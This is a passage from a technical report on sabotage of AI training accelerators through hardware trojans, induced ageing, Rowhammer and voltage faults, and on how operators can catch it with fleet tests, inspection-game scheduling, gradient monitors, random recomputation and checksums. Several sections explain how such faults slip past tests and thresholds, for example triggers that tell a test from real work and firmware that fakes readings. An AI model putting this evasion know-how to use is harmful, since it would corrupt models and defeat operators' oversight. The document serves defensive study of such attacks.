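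Kumar, Jovanovic and colleagues (2014), in *Parametric Trojans for Fault-Injection Attacks on Cryptographic Hardware*, altered transistors in a small encryption circuit so that it became unreliable when the supply voltage dropped. At 20% below normal voltage, faults occurred with a probability of 0.001. Tests at normal voltage would presumably find nothing. A long enough test at the lower voltage would find errors, but the manufacturer might well attribute them to a weak chip, since healthy chips also fail at low enough voltages.

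Faults of this type might be less uniform than other trojans, because no two chips have exactly the same delays. The same deliberate change could cause errors on some chips but not others, or only when the chips are hot. If so, comparing GPUs with each other, as SCOUT does, should detect these faults better than it detects trojans that make every chip fail identically. But the cause would be harder to identify, because scattered failures on a few machines look like ordinary defects.

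### Faults that look like ageing

Transistors slow down with use. In one common form of ageing, electric charge gets trapped in a transistor while it is on, which makes it slower to switch. Some of the damage reverses when the transistor is off. Designers allow for the slowdown by running the clock slower than a new chip could manage. *MAGIC* (Karimi, Kanuparthi and colleagues, 2015) puts this safety margin, called a guardband, at 5 to 10% of the chip's frequency, to cover a service life that is typically five years.

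Because the data passing through a circuit determines which transistors are on, software can influence how fast each part ages. The idea of exploiting ageing goes back at least to *Process reliability based trojans through NBTI and HCI effects* (Shiyanovskii, Wolff and colleagues, 2010).

Karimi and colleagues wrote a program that stresses one stage of OpenSPARC, an open-source processor, and used a mathematical model of ageing to estimate how much the stage would slow down. The estimated slowdown was 10.92% after one month, 13.25% after two and 16.8% after six, so the program would use up the guardband within the first month. It also got past existing circuits that detect and correct timing errors. In one of their scenarios, a manufacturer deliberately wears out equipment it has sold to another country, and the owner mistakes the failure for normal ageing.

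That attack eventually breaks the whole core. *Targeted Wearout Attacks in Microprocessor Cores* (Mashburn, Knechtel and colleagues, 2025) aimed for a fault that leaves the core working. The team aged a single path in the floating-point multiply-add unit of another open-source processor until one chosen bit was effectively stuck. Other programs that use the unit would then get wrong results without any warning. The attacker needs detailed knowledge of the circuit but can run the attack program with an ordinary user's permissions. The team estimated that the path wore out up to 7.1 times as fast as under standard benchmark programs.

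This estimate uses a formula in which the added delay on a path after time *t* is roughly *K* × *S* × *t*^(1/6), where *S* measures how heavily the data stresses the path and *K* combines physical constants such as temperature. The path fails when the added delay uses up its spare time, so its lifetime is proportional to 1/*S*^6. About 39% more stress makes a path wear out 7.1 times as fast, because 1.386^6 is about 7.1. A path that would normally last five years would then fail after about eight and a half months.

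A failure at that age would look like ordinary wear in a fleet, and the chip would have passed its factory test and burn-in. Mashburn and colleagues argue that later safeguards are weak too. Designers calculate guardbands for normal use, and on-chip timing monitors usually cover only the slowest paths, so an attacker can choose a path they don't cover. Amrouch, Sinanoglu and Knechtel (2021) similarly think that chip design in general does not yet account for threats from the subtle exploitation of ageing.

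Scheduled fleet tests should catch this fault more easily than the one in Ghandali's multiplier. Once a path has worn out, it fails for any data that needs it to switch in time, including a tester's data. But some of the wear reverses, and Mashburn and colleagues note that an attacker might use this to hide the evidence. A machine that engineers take out of production and leave idle for a while might therefore pass its test, much as ByteDance's GPU did after a reboot.

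Both ageing experiments used models of processor cores, not physically worn chips. A GPU has thousands of arithmetic units, so an attacker would also have to get the victim's work to run on the aged one. The 2026 proposal to make an accelerator's multiply-and-add units wear out early avoids this difficulty because it assumes the foundry or a supplier alters the units before delivery.

### Trojans in machine-learning accelerators

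Clements and Lao (2018) did the first study of this kind that they knew of, *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*. They considered a chip designed for one finished model, which recognises handwritten digits, and altered on average 0.03% of the artificial neurons in one of the model's layers. The altered model misread a chosen input but classified the test images as before, so an accuracy test did not reveal the change, even though the attacker had never seen those images.

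*Evil from Within* uses a more realistic accelerator, a commercial Xilinx design that can run different models. The researchers put it on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Their trojan replaced 30 parameters (0.069%) of a traffic-sign model and made the model read marked stop signs as right-of-way signs in 78.15% of cases. The trojan made the circuit 0.24% larger and did not slow it.

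According to *Evil from Within*, an accuracy test would not expose the trojan, because the small loss of accuracy resembles the loss from converting a model to low precision. Cryptographic checks on the model file would also miss it, since the file never changes. Comparing many of the accelerator's outputs with those of the same model running in software could work. Any disagreement would reveal a problem, although engineers would still not know what triggers it.

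That comparison is close to deterministic replay on different hardware, and it might work without the trigger. The trojan replaces the parameters whenever it detects the model, so the raw numbers may differ on ordinary inputs even when the final answer is the same. An exact comparison would catch those differences, which an accuracy test would miss.

In the most recent experiment, *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) tampered with FINN, an open-source tool that turns a trained model into an accelerator circuit for an FPGA. At each stage of the build, FINN checks the circuit by running a single input and comparing the output with the correct one, and it resets the circuit each time. The trojan activates only after several inputs, so the circuit passed every check.

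Once active, the six versions of the trojan reduced accuracy by between 0.90 and 82.84 percentage points. The worst version lowered accuracy from 92.96% to 10.12% on a digit-recognition model and from 84.19% to 10.00% on an image-recognition model. Random guessing among the ten possible answers would achieve 10%.

Anyone who ran a thousand images through the worst version would notice immediately, so only an unusually weak check would miss this trojan. The mildest version might be mistaken for a loss of precision. Ahmed and colleagues also show that other measurements would reveal little. Speed barely changed, and power consumption stayed within 9 milliwatts (about half a percent) of the original 1.6 and 2.1 watts. The circuit grew by up to 7.49% by one measure for the smaller model, but only someone with a clean version for comparison would know that.

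The reset is the part of the FINN check that matters for fleets, because a test that always starts from a fresh state can miss a fault that depends on what the chip did earlier. Fleetscanner's tests of drained machines are more likely to miss such faults than Ripple's tests.

### Faults induced after delivery

Rowhammer and voltage manipulation don't require an altered chip, so the useful question is whether ordinary logs would record the disturbance.

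The University of Toronto's Rowhammer demonstration used a real GPU, so it is closer to data-centre practice than most trojan experiments. *Evil from Within* describes Rowhammer as an unreliable general method of attack, citing earlier research in which a single bit flip could take days and an attack on a modern low-precision network needed several flips. These results come from various systems and predate the GPU demonstration, but they suggest that an attacker would fail many times before succeeding.

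Failed attempts could leave a record if ECC is on, because the operator can log each correction. A burst of corrected errors in neighbouring rows would stand out, although a failing memory chip can also produce clusters. With ECC off, nothing detects or logs the flips. Several flips in the same word could get past ECC, but an attacker who managed that would probably cause many smaller, logged errors in the process.

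Mashburn and colleagues describe the usual ways of disturbing a chip electrically, such as irregular clock pulses, voltage changes, electromagnetic pulses and lasers. These methods require physical access and a lot of trial and error. Attackers have also disturbed chips with software alone, misusing a processor's power-saving features to lower the voltage while raising the clock speed.

A change that lasts for minutes or hours should appear in a data centre's power and clock readings. ByteDance's engineers, for example, traced a training slowdown to GPUs running at the wrong clock speed. A disturbance lasting a fraction of a second could fall between two readings. Someone who controls the chip's firmware might also falsify the readings, since operators often depend on the chip to report its own voltage and clock speed.

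Abnormal readings would at least help distinguish deliberate faults from accidental ones. ByteDance's GPUs with accidental defects had the same clock speed and temperature as healthy ones, so a wrong result that coincides with an unexplained voltage drop would be unusual enough to investigate.

### Searching for the trojan itself

Engineers can examine the hardware directly instead of waiting for a wrong answer. Most methods compare the suspect chip or design with a trusted one, often called a golden reference.

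#### Imaging

Engineers can remove a chip's layers, photograph each one and compare the images with the intended layout. This destroys the chip, and Becker and colleagues describe it as expensive and slow for large circuits. They also say it reliably shows only the metal wiring, the polysilicon (which forms the transistors' gates) and the outline of the active areas. Doping changes affect none of these, so they are extremely difficult to find this way. The timing and voltage trojans that add no circuitry could also be hard to see.

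Imaging is more useful against a foundry that adds circuitry to a trojan-free design, because the designer has the correct layout to compare with. *Evil from Within* considers the harder case, in which the trojan is already in the design. Engineers would then have to reconstruct an unfamiliar circuit from electron-microscope images and recognise the malicious part. A state might have the resources to do this for one chip, but the effort does not scale to many.

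#### Side-channel comparison

Power consumption and signal delays can reveal extra circuitry without destroying the chip. *On Detecting Delay Anomalies Introduced by Hardware Trojans* (Ismari, Plusquellic and colleagues, 2016) looks for the small, systematic delays that a trojan adds to nearby paths. *Ingress of threshold voltage triggered hardware trojan* (2020) proposes sensors inside an FPGA that measure delay changes as transistors age. Sensors like these seem the most relevant to faults that imitate wear, because they could show that a path is ageing unusually fast before any errors occur.

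Normal manufacturing variation is the main obstacle. *Hardware Trojans II* (2018), a set of University of New Mexico course notes, explains that every chip's delays differ slightly and that testers have to distinguish these differences from a trojan's effects. A threshold set too low causes false alarms, and one set too high lets altered chips into service. The problem is worse for large chips. The trojan in *FINN-Tro* changed power consumption by up to 9 milliwatts on a device that used about 2 watts, whereas a data-centre GPU uses hundreds of watts.

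Getting a clean reference chip is also difficult, and Becker and colleagues ask on their own slides how to do it. A chip from another production run might serve if the foundry altered only some runs, but if the trojan is in the design, every chip has it.

#### Structural analysis

Other tools inspect a design before manufacture by analysing its netlist, a complete list of its gates and the wires between them. In *SALTY*, Mahfuz, Gaikwad and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to recognise wires that belong to trojans. The network needs no trusted version of the design, and the team tested it on circuits unlike those it had learned from. Across 16 standard test circuits, it flagged 98.47% of trojan wires on average and correctly passed 98.14% of the others. Seven earlier tools flagged between 82% and 95% of trojan wires on average, though some gave fewer false alarms.

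The averages hide a difference between two groups of test circuits, which the circuit-by-circuit results in SALTY make it possible to calculate:

| Test circuits | Trojan wires flagged | Normal wires wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Eight serial-port circuits | 100% | 3.67% |
| Eight larger benchmark circuits | 96.9% | 0.06% |

The false-alarm rate is much lower on the larger circuits, which is encouraging because real designs are far larger. But a rate of 0.06% would still flag 600,000 normal wires in a design with a billion. A real trojan's wires would tend to sit close together, so reviewers would not have to check each flagged wire separately, but nobody has shown that the method works at that scale.

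A data-centre operator usually can't run such a tool, because it needs the netlist, which belongs to the chip's designer. The designer can use the tool to check blocks bought from other firms. It would not detect a trojan added at the foundry, because the netlist is finished by then. It would also miss the doping, timing and ageing faults that leave every gate and wire as the designer drew it.

Researchers have begun to run automated security checks on real accelerator designs, but not yet on designs containing trojans. Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, used language models to plan tests for one module of NVDLA, an open-source NVIDIA accelerator. The tests showed that the module forwarded requests without checking whether the sender had permission. The team notes that this might be harmless if another part of the system checks permissions.

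### No demonstration on a training accelerator

*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* relies on earlier work for its claim that accelerator trojans can corrupt models. *Evil from Within* argues that its trojan would transfer easily to Google's TPU because the architectures are similar, but it did not test this. No published experiment seems to have put a trojan into a chip that was training a model.

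The experiments so far differ from training in ways that could help either the attacker or the defender. In the inference experiments, the attacker knew the finished model or at least the task, whereas a model in training keeps changing, which could make an attack harder to design. But training is also harder to check. Anyone can check an inference accelerator's outputs fairly easily by running the same model in software, while repeating months of training on trusted hardware would cost about as much as the original run, so operators can only recheck samples of the work.

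Training clusters also have defences that none of these experiments tested. ByteDance's checksums should catch a multiplier like Ghandali's when it gives a wrong result on real data, provided the recomputation used to confirm the error does not repeat it. The same check should catch errors from an aged path, and so should a comparison with a GPU that has not aged in the same way.

Researchers could test the detection of deliberate faults without manufacturing a malicious chip. They could replay designed error patterns in software, as Tyagi and colleagues did with accidental ones. A second team that did not know which runs contained the designed errors could then apply the usual monitoring and checksums. Researchers could compare the resulting detection rate with those for accidental faults, although software replay could not imitate the effects of heat, voltage or wear.

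## The mathematics of screening against chance and against an opponent

Suppose a defective chip gives a wrong result in a fraction *p* of the runs of a test. Then *n* independent runs all give the right result with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so at least one run exposes the chip with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

This formula suits accidental faults, because nobody chose *p* and the tester only has to make *n* large enough. It is much less useful against a saboteur, who can choose *p*. A defender then needs a probability that the saboteur doesn't control, and the obvious source is the defender's own random choices.

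### Rare errors need very many runs

Lei and colleagues repeated one failing matrix multiplication 920,000 times. If a chip gets such a multiplication wrong once in a million runs, 920,000 repetitions have about a 60% chance of showing an error. If it errs once in a hundred million runs, the lowest rate ByteDance has recorded, the chance drops to 0.9%. For a 95% chance of detection, the number of runs has to be about 3/*p*:

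| Occurrence rate | Runs for a 95% chance of detection | Time at one millisecond per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 0.3 seconds |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 seconds |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 3.5 days |

These times cover one routine in one number format with one range of inputs. Testing a hundred such combinations for the rarest errors would occupy the chip for most of a year.

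The rule also limits what a clean test can prove. A million runs without an error make it unlikely that the chip errs more than about three times in a million, but they provide almost no evidence about lower rates. Nobody has published how occurrence rates are distributed among defective chips. If the rates were spread evenly over the powers of ten between 100% and one in a hundred million, a million runs would catch roughly three quarters of the defective chips, and ten million runs would catch about another eighth.

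It also matters what the rate counts. Lei and colleagues give an error rate of two in a billion for their faulty multiplication. This can't be a rate per repetition, because 920,000 repetitions would almost certainly have shown no errors, and they saw three different wrong outcomes. The rate is presumably per number in the output. A matrix with a million entries would then contain an error about once in 500 multiplications, which is far easier to detect than one error in 500 million multiplications.

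The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, but real errors often aren't. On the two worst nodes in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, errors peaked in the first few steps, probably because starting a training run puts more load on the whole system. On other nodes, errors came in bursts. A million runs within one hour could all fall in a quiet stretch, so the same number spread over a month would be more likely to detect the faulty chip.

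### A fault that never errs under test

The *p* in the formula is the error rate under test conditions, which can differ from the rate during real work. An accidental defect may have a very low *p* by chance, but a saboteur who knows the tests can design a fault with *p* = 0. The detection probability is then 0 for every *n*, so repeating the same tests doesn't help.

A saboteur who doesn't know the tests can still make the fault very unlikely to appear during testing by choosing a rare trigger. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit pattern and the tester sends the chip a billion random patterns a second, the chance of hitting the trigger within a year is about 0.17%.

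The defender's odds improve with the size of the fleet if the saboteur has put the same trojan into every chip. Ten thousand chips that each test different random patterns would together almost certainly hit the trigger within a year. The tests would expose the trojan only if they compare results with correct answers from hardware without it. A 128-bit trigger would be far too long to find this way. But ordinary training data wouldn't contain it either, so the saboteur would need a way to feed it to the chip.

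### Inspection games

Much of the mathematics of testing against an opponent comes from arms control. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995) survey the field in *Inspection Games* and treat inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing in which the inspector must use a few inspections strategically. Operators built fleet screening as quality control, which differs from these games because no adversary acts strategically. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) draw this distinction in *Inspection Games over Time*, a monograph funded to support nuclear safeguards.

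If an operator can test a machine in only one of *T* time windows, a saboteur who knows which one can keep the fault inactive during it and avoid detection. If the operator picks the window at random, a fault active in *m* windows overlaps with the test with probability *m*/*T*. With one test in 45 days, a fault active on a single day has a 2% chance of detection, and one active on 30 days has a 67% chance. The saboteur can lower the risk of detection only by leaving the fault inactive for longer, which also reduces the damage.

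Avenhaus and Krieger solve a more general version, with *k* inspections over *L* periods, a violation that lasts one period, and a probability β that an inspection misses a violation in progress. If there are no false alarms, the inspector should give every period the same chance of inspection, *k*/*L*, and the violator should choose a period at random. The probability of detection is then (1 − β)*k*/*L*.

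They also work out when inspection deters. If a violator gains *d* from an undetected violation, loses *b* when caught, and is detected with probability *w*, the expected gain is *d*(1 − *w*) − *bw*, which is negative once *w* exceeds 1/(1 + *b*/*d*). Their example is a museum with a 12-hour night shift, where a theft takes 15 minutes, so *L* is 48. If a thief would lose three times as much by getting caught as the theft would bring, *w* has to exceed 1/4, so the guard has to make more than 12 rounds a night. A guard who notices only half of the thefts in progress has to make twice as many rounds. If the guard notices a quarter of them or fewer, no number of rounds is enough.

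A hardware saboteur probably loses little by getting caught. Operators usually replace a faulty chip without a full diagnosis, so the saboteur loses one chip and attracts no suspicion. If this loss, *b*, is a tenth of *d*, the gain from an undetected fault, detection has to be more than 91% likely before sabotage stops being worthwhile. Random tests can still remove faulty chips and limit the damage, but they are unlikely to deter anyone unless operators also get better at tracing faults to the people who caused them.

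#### Opponents that can see the tests

Some faults could respond to earlier tests, for instance through tampered firmware. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) builds on a classic game by Dresher in which the violator can count the inspector's visits.

In a game with two periods, one inspection and equal stakes, a successful violation gains 1 and a detected one loses 1. The inspector comes in the first period with probability *x*. A violator who acts in that period expects (1 − *x*) − *x* = 1 − 2*x*. A violator who waits sees whether the inspection has happened. If it has, the second period is safe and a violation gains 1. If it hasn't, it will happen in the second period, so the violator does nothing. Waiting is therefore worth *x*. The inspector does best when the two options are worth the same, at *x* = 1/3. The inspection should come in the second period twice as often as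 in the first, because an early inspection leaves the second period unguarded.

Fixed test intervals leave the same kind of gap. If operators test every machine once every 45 days, a machine that has just passed won't be tested again for more than six weeks. They could avoid this, with the same average number of tests, by having software decide each night, with probability 1/45, whether to test a machine. The date of the last test would then not help anyone predict the next one. If a fault were active only for the 30 nights after a test, the chance of another test during that time would be about 49% instead of zero.

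Some machines cannot be tested while they are in use, which leaves no tests to randomise. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* notes that the cloud provider could run its fleet tests only when no customer was using a node, so a training run of several months might go by without a test.

von Stengel also analyses what happens if the inspector publicly commits to a random schedule. The inspector does better than without the announcement, because the violator then behaves legally for as long as inspections remain. This suggests that an operator could publish how it randomises its tests, as long as the actual dates stay secret. A trojan already in the silicon can't respond to such an announcement, so it would have to reach the saboteur before the chip's design was final.

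#### Faults that stay active

Some faults, once active, keep causing errors until somebody removes the chip. The operator then cares mainly about how long the chip stays in use from that point. Avenhaus and Krieger also analyse this case, with a guaranteed inspection at the end of the period and one extra inspection earlier.

Suppose the period is a year. If the extra inspection always comes at midyear, a violator who starts on the first day or just after that inspection can go undetected for about 182 days. If the date is instead drawn from the best probability distribution, the expected time falls to 365/*e*, or about 134 days. The inspection then always comes within the first 231 days, because a violation that starts later has at most 134 days left before the final inspection.

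If the violator can see the inspection and wait for it to pass, this advantage disappears. The expected time is again about 182 days, and the inspector can't do better than a fixed visit at midyear. Surprise helps against a persistent fault only if the fault, or whoever controls it, can't detect that it has been tested. Against short violations like Dresher's, random timing helps even when the violator is watching.

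#### Telling a test from real work

All of these calculations assume that a test can expose an active fault. If the fault's trigger depends on something that differs between tests and real work, every test misses it. Then β is 1, and (1 − β)*k*/*L* is zero for any number of tests. Random timing hides when the tests will happen, but the tests still differ from real work.

Tests often differ from real work in obvious ways. For example, the cloud provider's fleet tests include a small training run and compare its outputs with precomputed values. A fault that became active only after several hours of continuous training would presumably go undetected, whenever the test was run.

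Replaying production work removes most of these differences. Zheng and colleagues chose not to use a smaller diagnostic model for SDCHunter because rare faults can depend on the production run's exact sequence of routines, range of values and order of communication. They were concerned with accidental faults, but the same choice means that the input reaching a deliberate fault differs little between a replay and the original run.

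Even a replay leaves some signs of a test, such as a freshly loaded checkpoint or the chip's total running time. The operator can avoid these too by having software record the results of the suspect chip's real work and repeating the computation later on another chip.

### What a threshold lets through

Loss and gradient monitors track these values during real work and raise an alarm when one leaves its normal range. They don't have to recognise a test or a trigger. Their weakness is that someone has to decide how wide the normal range is.

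If a logged quantity follows a normal distribution, an alarm set at three standard deviations from the average goes off by chance about once in 370 steps, or 270 times in a run of 100,000. Engineers would soon ignore it. An alarm set at five standard deviations almost never goes off by chance, but it also misses most smaller deviations. Avenhaus and Krieger note that, in general, as the probability of a false alarm approaches zero, the probability of missing a violation approaches one.

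Zheng and colleagues changed a tenth of the values in a training run by 1% or 10%. The loss initially differed from the clean run's by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training went on. In a separate experiment with injected errors, a loss monitor caught 16% of them and a gradient-norm monitor 17%, on average more than 100 steps late.

#### Attacks within the normal range

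Researchers have studied deliberate deviations of this kind in distributed training, where many computers, called workers, each compute part of an update. They call a worker Byzantine if it may send arbitrary results, whether because it malfunctions or because someone controls it. Early defences discarded outliers instead of averaging all the workers' results. Their designers assumed that an attacker would have to make large changes to do any harm.

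*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that this assumption was wrong. Small changes to many parameters, all within the workers' normal spread, got past every defence then available. With 20% of the workers corrupted, the accuracy of an image-recognition model fell by 50%. Baruch and colleagues also gave models hidden behaviours that an attacker could trigger later, without lowering the models' normal accuracy.

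Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, explained that the defences failed because a deviation too small to notice in one step can accumulate over many. They proved that any rule that doesn't track individual workers from step to step will never reach the best solution on some training problems. The remaining error is at least proportional to δσ²/μ, where δ is the share of corrupted workers, σ² is the variance of the noise in each worker's gradient and μ measures how steeply the loss rises around its minimum.

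Their remedy is to use momentum, a running average of each worker's gradients. Suppose one worker's value is off by a tenth of a standard deviation at every step, which is too little to detect in a single step. Averaging over 2,500 steps shrinks the random scatter fifty-fold, to 0.02 standard deviations, but leaves the offset at 0.1. The offset is then five times the scatter and easy to detect.

This could work for a faulty chip, because the fault stays in the same chip from one step to the next. Karimireddy and colleagues show that if different workers can be corrupted in each round, no algorithm can guarantee success. Operators would need to keep statistics for each device, whereas ordinary training needs only the combined gradient. A trojan in every chip would also shift all the averages in the same way, so comparing them would not reveal it.

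Rules that discard outliers can distort the average even when nobody is attacking. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of an odd number of workers that each report +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true average is 0, but the median is always +1 or −1, however many workers there are. In training, such rules can ignore rare but informative examples. This happens when a few gradients are much larger than the rest, which is common in language tasks, so developers of language models have good reason to keep the ordinary average.

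The results for Byzantine workers probably overstate what a faulty chip can do. Karimireddy and colleagues assume that a corrupted worker can send any message and has access to what the other workers have computed. A tampered multiplier receives only two numbers, which don't reveal which direction would harm the model. Direction matters because, after 10,000 steps, equal errors in the same direction add up to 10,000 times the size of one, while equal errors in random directions typically add up to only about 100 times. Someone who controls the firmware or the training software is closer to a Byzantine worker.

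#### How much averaging protects

Training clusters average gradients over many groups of chips, which is the best reason to doubt that one bad chip could do much while its errors stay within the normal range. Suppose *n* groups each compute a gradient with random scatter σ, and one group's gradient is also off by σ in a fixed direction. This error shifts the average by σ/*n*, while the average's random scatter is σ/√*n*, so with 128 groups the shift is about 9% of the scatter. If a fifth of the groups were off by the same amount in the same direction, the shift would be more than twice the scatter. Baruch and colleagues' experiments with 20% corrupted workers are therefore a poor guide to what a single chip can do.

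A persistent shift still builds up while random scatter partly cancels. In the example with 128 groups, the accumulated shift from one group matches the accumulated scatter after 128 steps. The shift eventually stops growing because the true gradient pulls the model back more strongly as it moves away from the best solution, and training settles where this pull balances the fault. The fault's final effect on the parameters is then about 1/128 of what it would have been without averaging.

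Averaging does little against an enormous error, but a monitor should catch one that large. Errors can also enter after the averaging. If one device computes part of the final update and sends it to all the others, its errors reach them at full size.

Karimireddy and colleagues' theorem also doesn't cover a single faulty worker, because it requires at least 4(1 + log *t*) corrupted workers for a run of *t* steps, which is about 50 for 100,000 steps. A bad production batch or a trojan in the chip's design could easily corrupt more than that.

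### Random recomputation

Recomputing a random sample of training steps on other hardware takes much less compute than recomputing every step, which would double the total. After a device finishes a step, the software has another device repeat it with probability *q* and compares the results. If a fault corrupts *m* steps, the chance of checking at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*.

This formula has the same form as the one for accidental faults, but *q* comes from the operator's random numbers. A rarer trigger reduces the number of corrupted steps but not the chance that the software checks each one.

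| Corrupted steps on one device | 1 step in 1,000 checked | 1 step in 100 checked | 1 step in 10 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | about 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Extra computing | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

These odds are fairly good against a saboteur who wants general degradation. In Altenbernd and colleagues' experiments, damaging faults raised the final loss when they occurred at one step in ten or one in a hundred, but not at one in a thousand. In a run of 100,000 steps, faults at those rates would corrupt 10,000, 1,000 and 100 steps. Checking one step in a thousand would almost certainly catch the first, and would catch the second 63% of the time and the third about 10% of the time. If the experimental results held for a run of that length, most of the faults it missed would do little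 harm.

Screening has poor odds of catching a saboteur who needs to corrupt only one training step. For a 95% chance of catching it, the operator would have to repeat 95% of the training, which takes almost as much compute as checking everything. It isn't clear whether corrupting one step could help a saboteur without causing a visible jump in the loss.

A saboteur who uses more devices is easier to catch. If 100 devices each corrupt 100 steps, they produce 10,000 corrupted device-steps, and checking a random one in a thousand of all device-steps will almost certainly find at least one of them.

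Operators can also divide the checking more finely. In SCOUT's example, checking one of 50 layers every 20 steps covers each layer once every 1,000 steps. The overhead stays at about 0.1% if the check uses a single version of the input. A fault that affects every layer would show up much sooner than one that affects only one.

A failed check also helps to date the corruption. If a device makes errors at every step, the fault must have begun after its last clean check, typically about a thousand steps earlier. If it makes errors at only one step in a hundred, each check is still 99% likely to come back clean after the fault has begun. Engineers would then need to repeat many earlier steps to find when the fault began, which they could do only if the software had saved what was needed to reproduce those steps.

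#### Conditions for a useful check

Comparing two devices' results requires deterministic training, because any tolerance for rounding differences would also allow a saboteur's errors within that tolerance. The comparison can catch an error that never recurs, since the second device only has to produce the right answer.

The device must not be able to predict which steps the software will check. If the checks rotate through the layers in a fixed order, someone who controls the firmware could learn the order and corrupt only the layers that aren't due for a check. The software should therefore choose which steps to check after the device has delivered its result, using random numbers the device can't read. It should also record what leaves the device, because tampered firmware could report a hash of the correct result while sending out a wrong one.

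#### Common-mode faults

The checking device must also be free of the fault, because if it repeats the original error exactly, the results match and the check passes. Suppose this happens with probability *c* whenever the software checks a corrupted step. The probability of detection becomes 1 − (1 − *q*(1 − *c*))^*m*, where *c* plays the same role as β in the inspection game. When *c* is 1, recomputation never detects the corruption.

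For accidental defects, *c* is close to zero. If one chip in a thousand is defective, two chips picked at random are both defective about once in a million pairs, and they would still have to make the same error on the same numbers. SDCHunter relies on this and can handle several defective groups, as long as they don't all produce the same wrong hash.

A trojan in the chip's design breaks this assumption, because every chip of that model may repeat the error. A foundry might instead alter only some production runs. If half of the chips carry the trojan and the software picks the checker at random, *c* is about one half. Checking one step in a thousand would then have about a 78% chance of catching at least one of 3,000 corrupted steps, instead of 95%.

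Disagreement between chips doesn't show which one is wrong, however. If more than half the chips in a vote share the fault, the vote will mark the healthy ones as defective. Replacing those with chips from the altered production runs would make the problem worse.

An independent checker avoids this problem. If rounding differences rule out another company's accelerator, ordinary processors could emulate the original accelerator's arithmetic bit for bit in software. The emulation would be very slow, so it could check only a tiny sample of individual output values. If it checked one value in a million, it would have a 95% chance of catching a fault that had corrupted about three million values. A large training run computes so many values that a fault could reach that number quickly. The operator would need to know exactly how the accelerator rounds and in what order it adds, which the chip's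 designer may not publish.

Random checksums can check a matrix multiplication without repeating it. In the earlier example, a GPU returned 39 and 54 instead of 43 and 50, so the errors of −4 and +4 cancelled and the total was still right. If the software first multiplies each column by a random weight of 0 or 1, the errors cancel only when both columns get the same weight, which happens half the time. For any pattern of errors, at most half of the possible weightings miss it, so ten independent weightings would all miss it at most about once in a thousand times.

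An ordinary processor could run this check, since each weighting takes far less work than the full multiplication. The software would have to draw the weights after the accelerator has delivered its result, so that nobody could arrange for the errors to cancel. The check still needs a small tolerance for rounding, and it covers only matrix multiplication.

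## Cases of disguised sabotage, and how a bad chip comes under suspicion

Recomputing on independent hardware can show that a chip gave a wrong answer, but not that somebody intended it. There is no public example of a sabotaged AI chip to show what intent looks like, so the nearest evidence comes from sabotage and deception elsewhere. In the cases below, software or a person caused the damage, and the chips were sound.

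### Damage that looked like wear

Stuxnet is malicious software that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges spun uranium gas at high speed. The oldest known version, which the security firm Symantec says existed by November 2007, closed valves so that gas pressure rose and strained the centrifuges' rotors. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) explains that the software recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop during each attack, so operators and alarm programs saw nothing unusual. Symantec found that it also ignored operators' attempts to change the valves.

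Langner thinks the attackers deliberately held back. If they had let the pressure keep rising, they could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once, but Iranian engineers would have found the cause fairly easily from the wreckage. The software monitored the centrifuges and ended the attack early, so that rotors would break sooner than normal, often not during the attack itself. Natanz used an old, unreliable design and was built to keep running while individual centrifuges failed, so a few extra failures would not have looked strange.

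In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) compared this with a normal failure rate of up to 10% a year. The plant had at most 8,692 centrifuges, so about 870 failures would have been normal over a whole year, but these came within a few months. Most of the visible trouble was in one section. A badly made batch could have explained that, although it was odd that the batch had run for so long before failing and that the section built earlier had run fairly well. Albright and colleagues had already published analyses of Stuxnet's code, but they left the cause open.

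Stuxnet was exposed because it spread, not because it broke centrifuges. An earlier version changed the pressure in the centrifuges, and a later one changed rotor speeds and could copy itself between Windows computers. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, a news report from May 2026, says that Stuxnet stayed hidden for three years, until it spread beyond Natanz and crashed machines elsewhere. A Belarusian antivirus firm found it in 2010. Somebody had uploaded the earlier version to a public malware-scanning site in 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was, and Langner doubts that anyone would have recognised it without the later one.

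Sabotage could also pass for ordinary failure in a GPU fleet, since ByteDance's records show many defects appearing after months of use. The operator could notice an unusual number of failures only by counting them, and rapid replacement can hide the excess. Albright and colleagues thought it might have done so in other parts of Natanz. Tampered firmware could report a normal voltage, like the replayed readings at Natanz, and a meter outside the chip would help reveal this. Similarly, Langner points out that staff at Natanz could have heard the rotors slow down and speed up if they had taken off their ear protection.

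The comparison with Stuxnet is weaker in other ways. A wrong result leaves no broken part to examine, but engineers can check it by repeating the calculation on another machine. They have no such check for a worn rotor. Analysts anywhere could study copies of Stuxnet, but a hardware trojan stays in the silicon, so an outside analyst would need the chip itself.

### Wrong answers that a second computer confirmed

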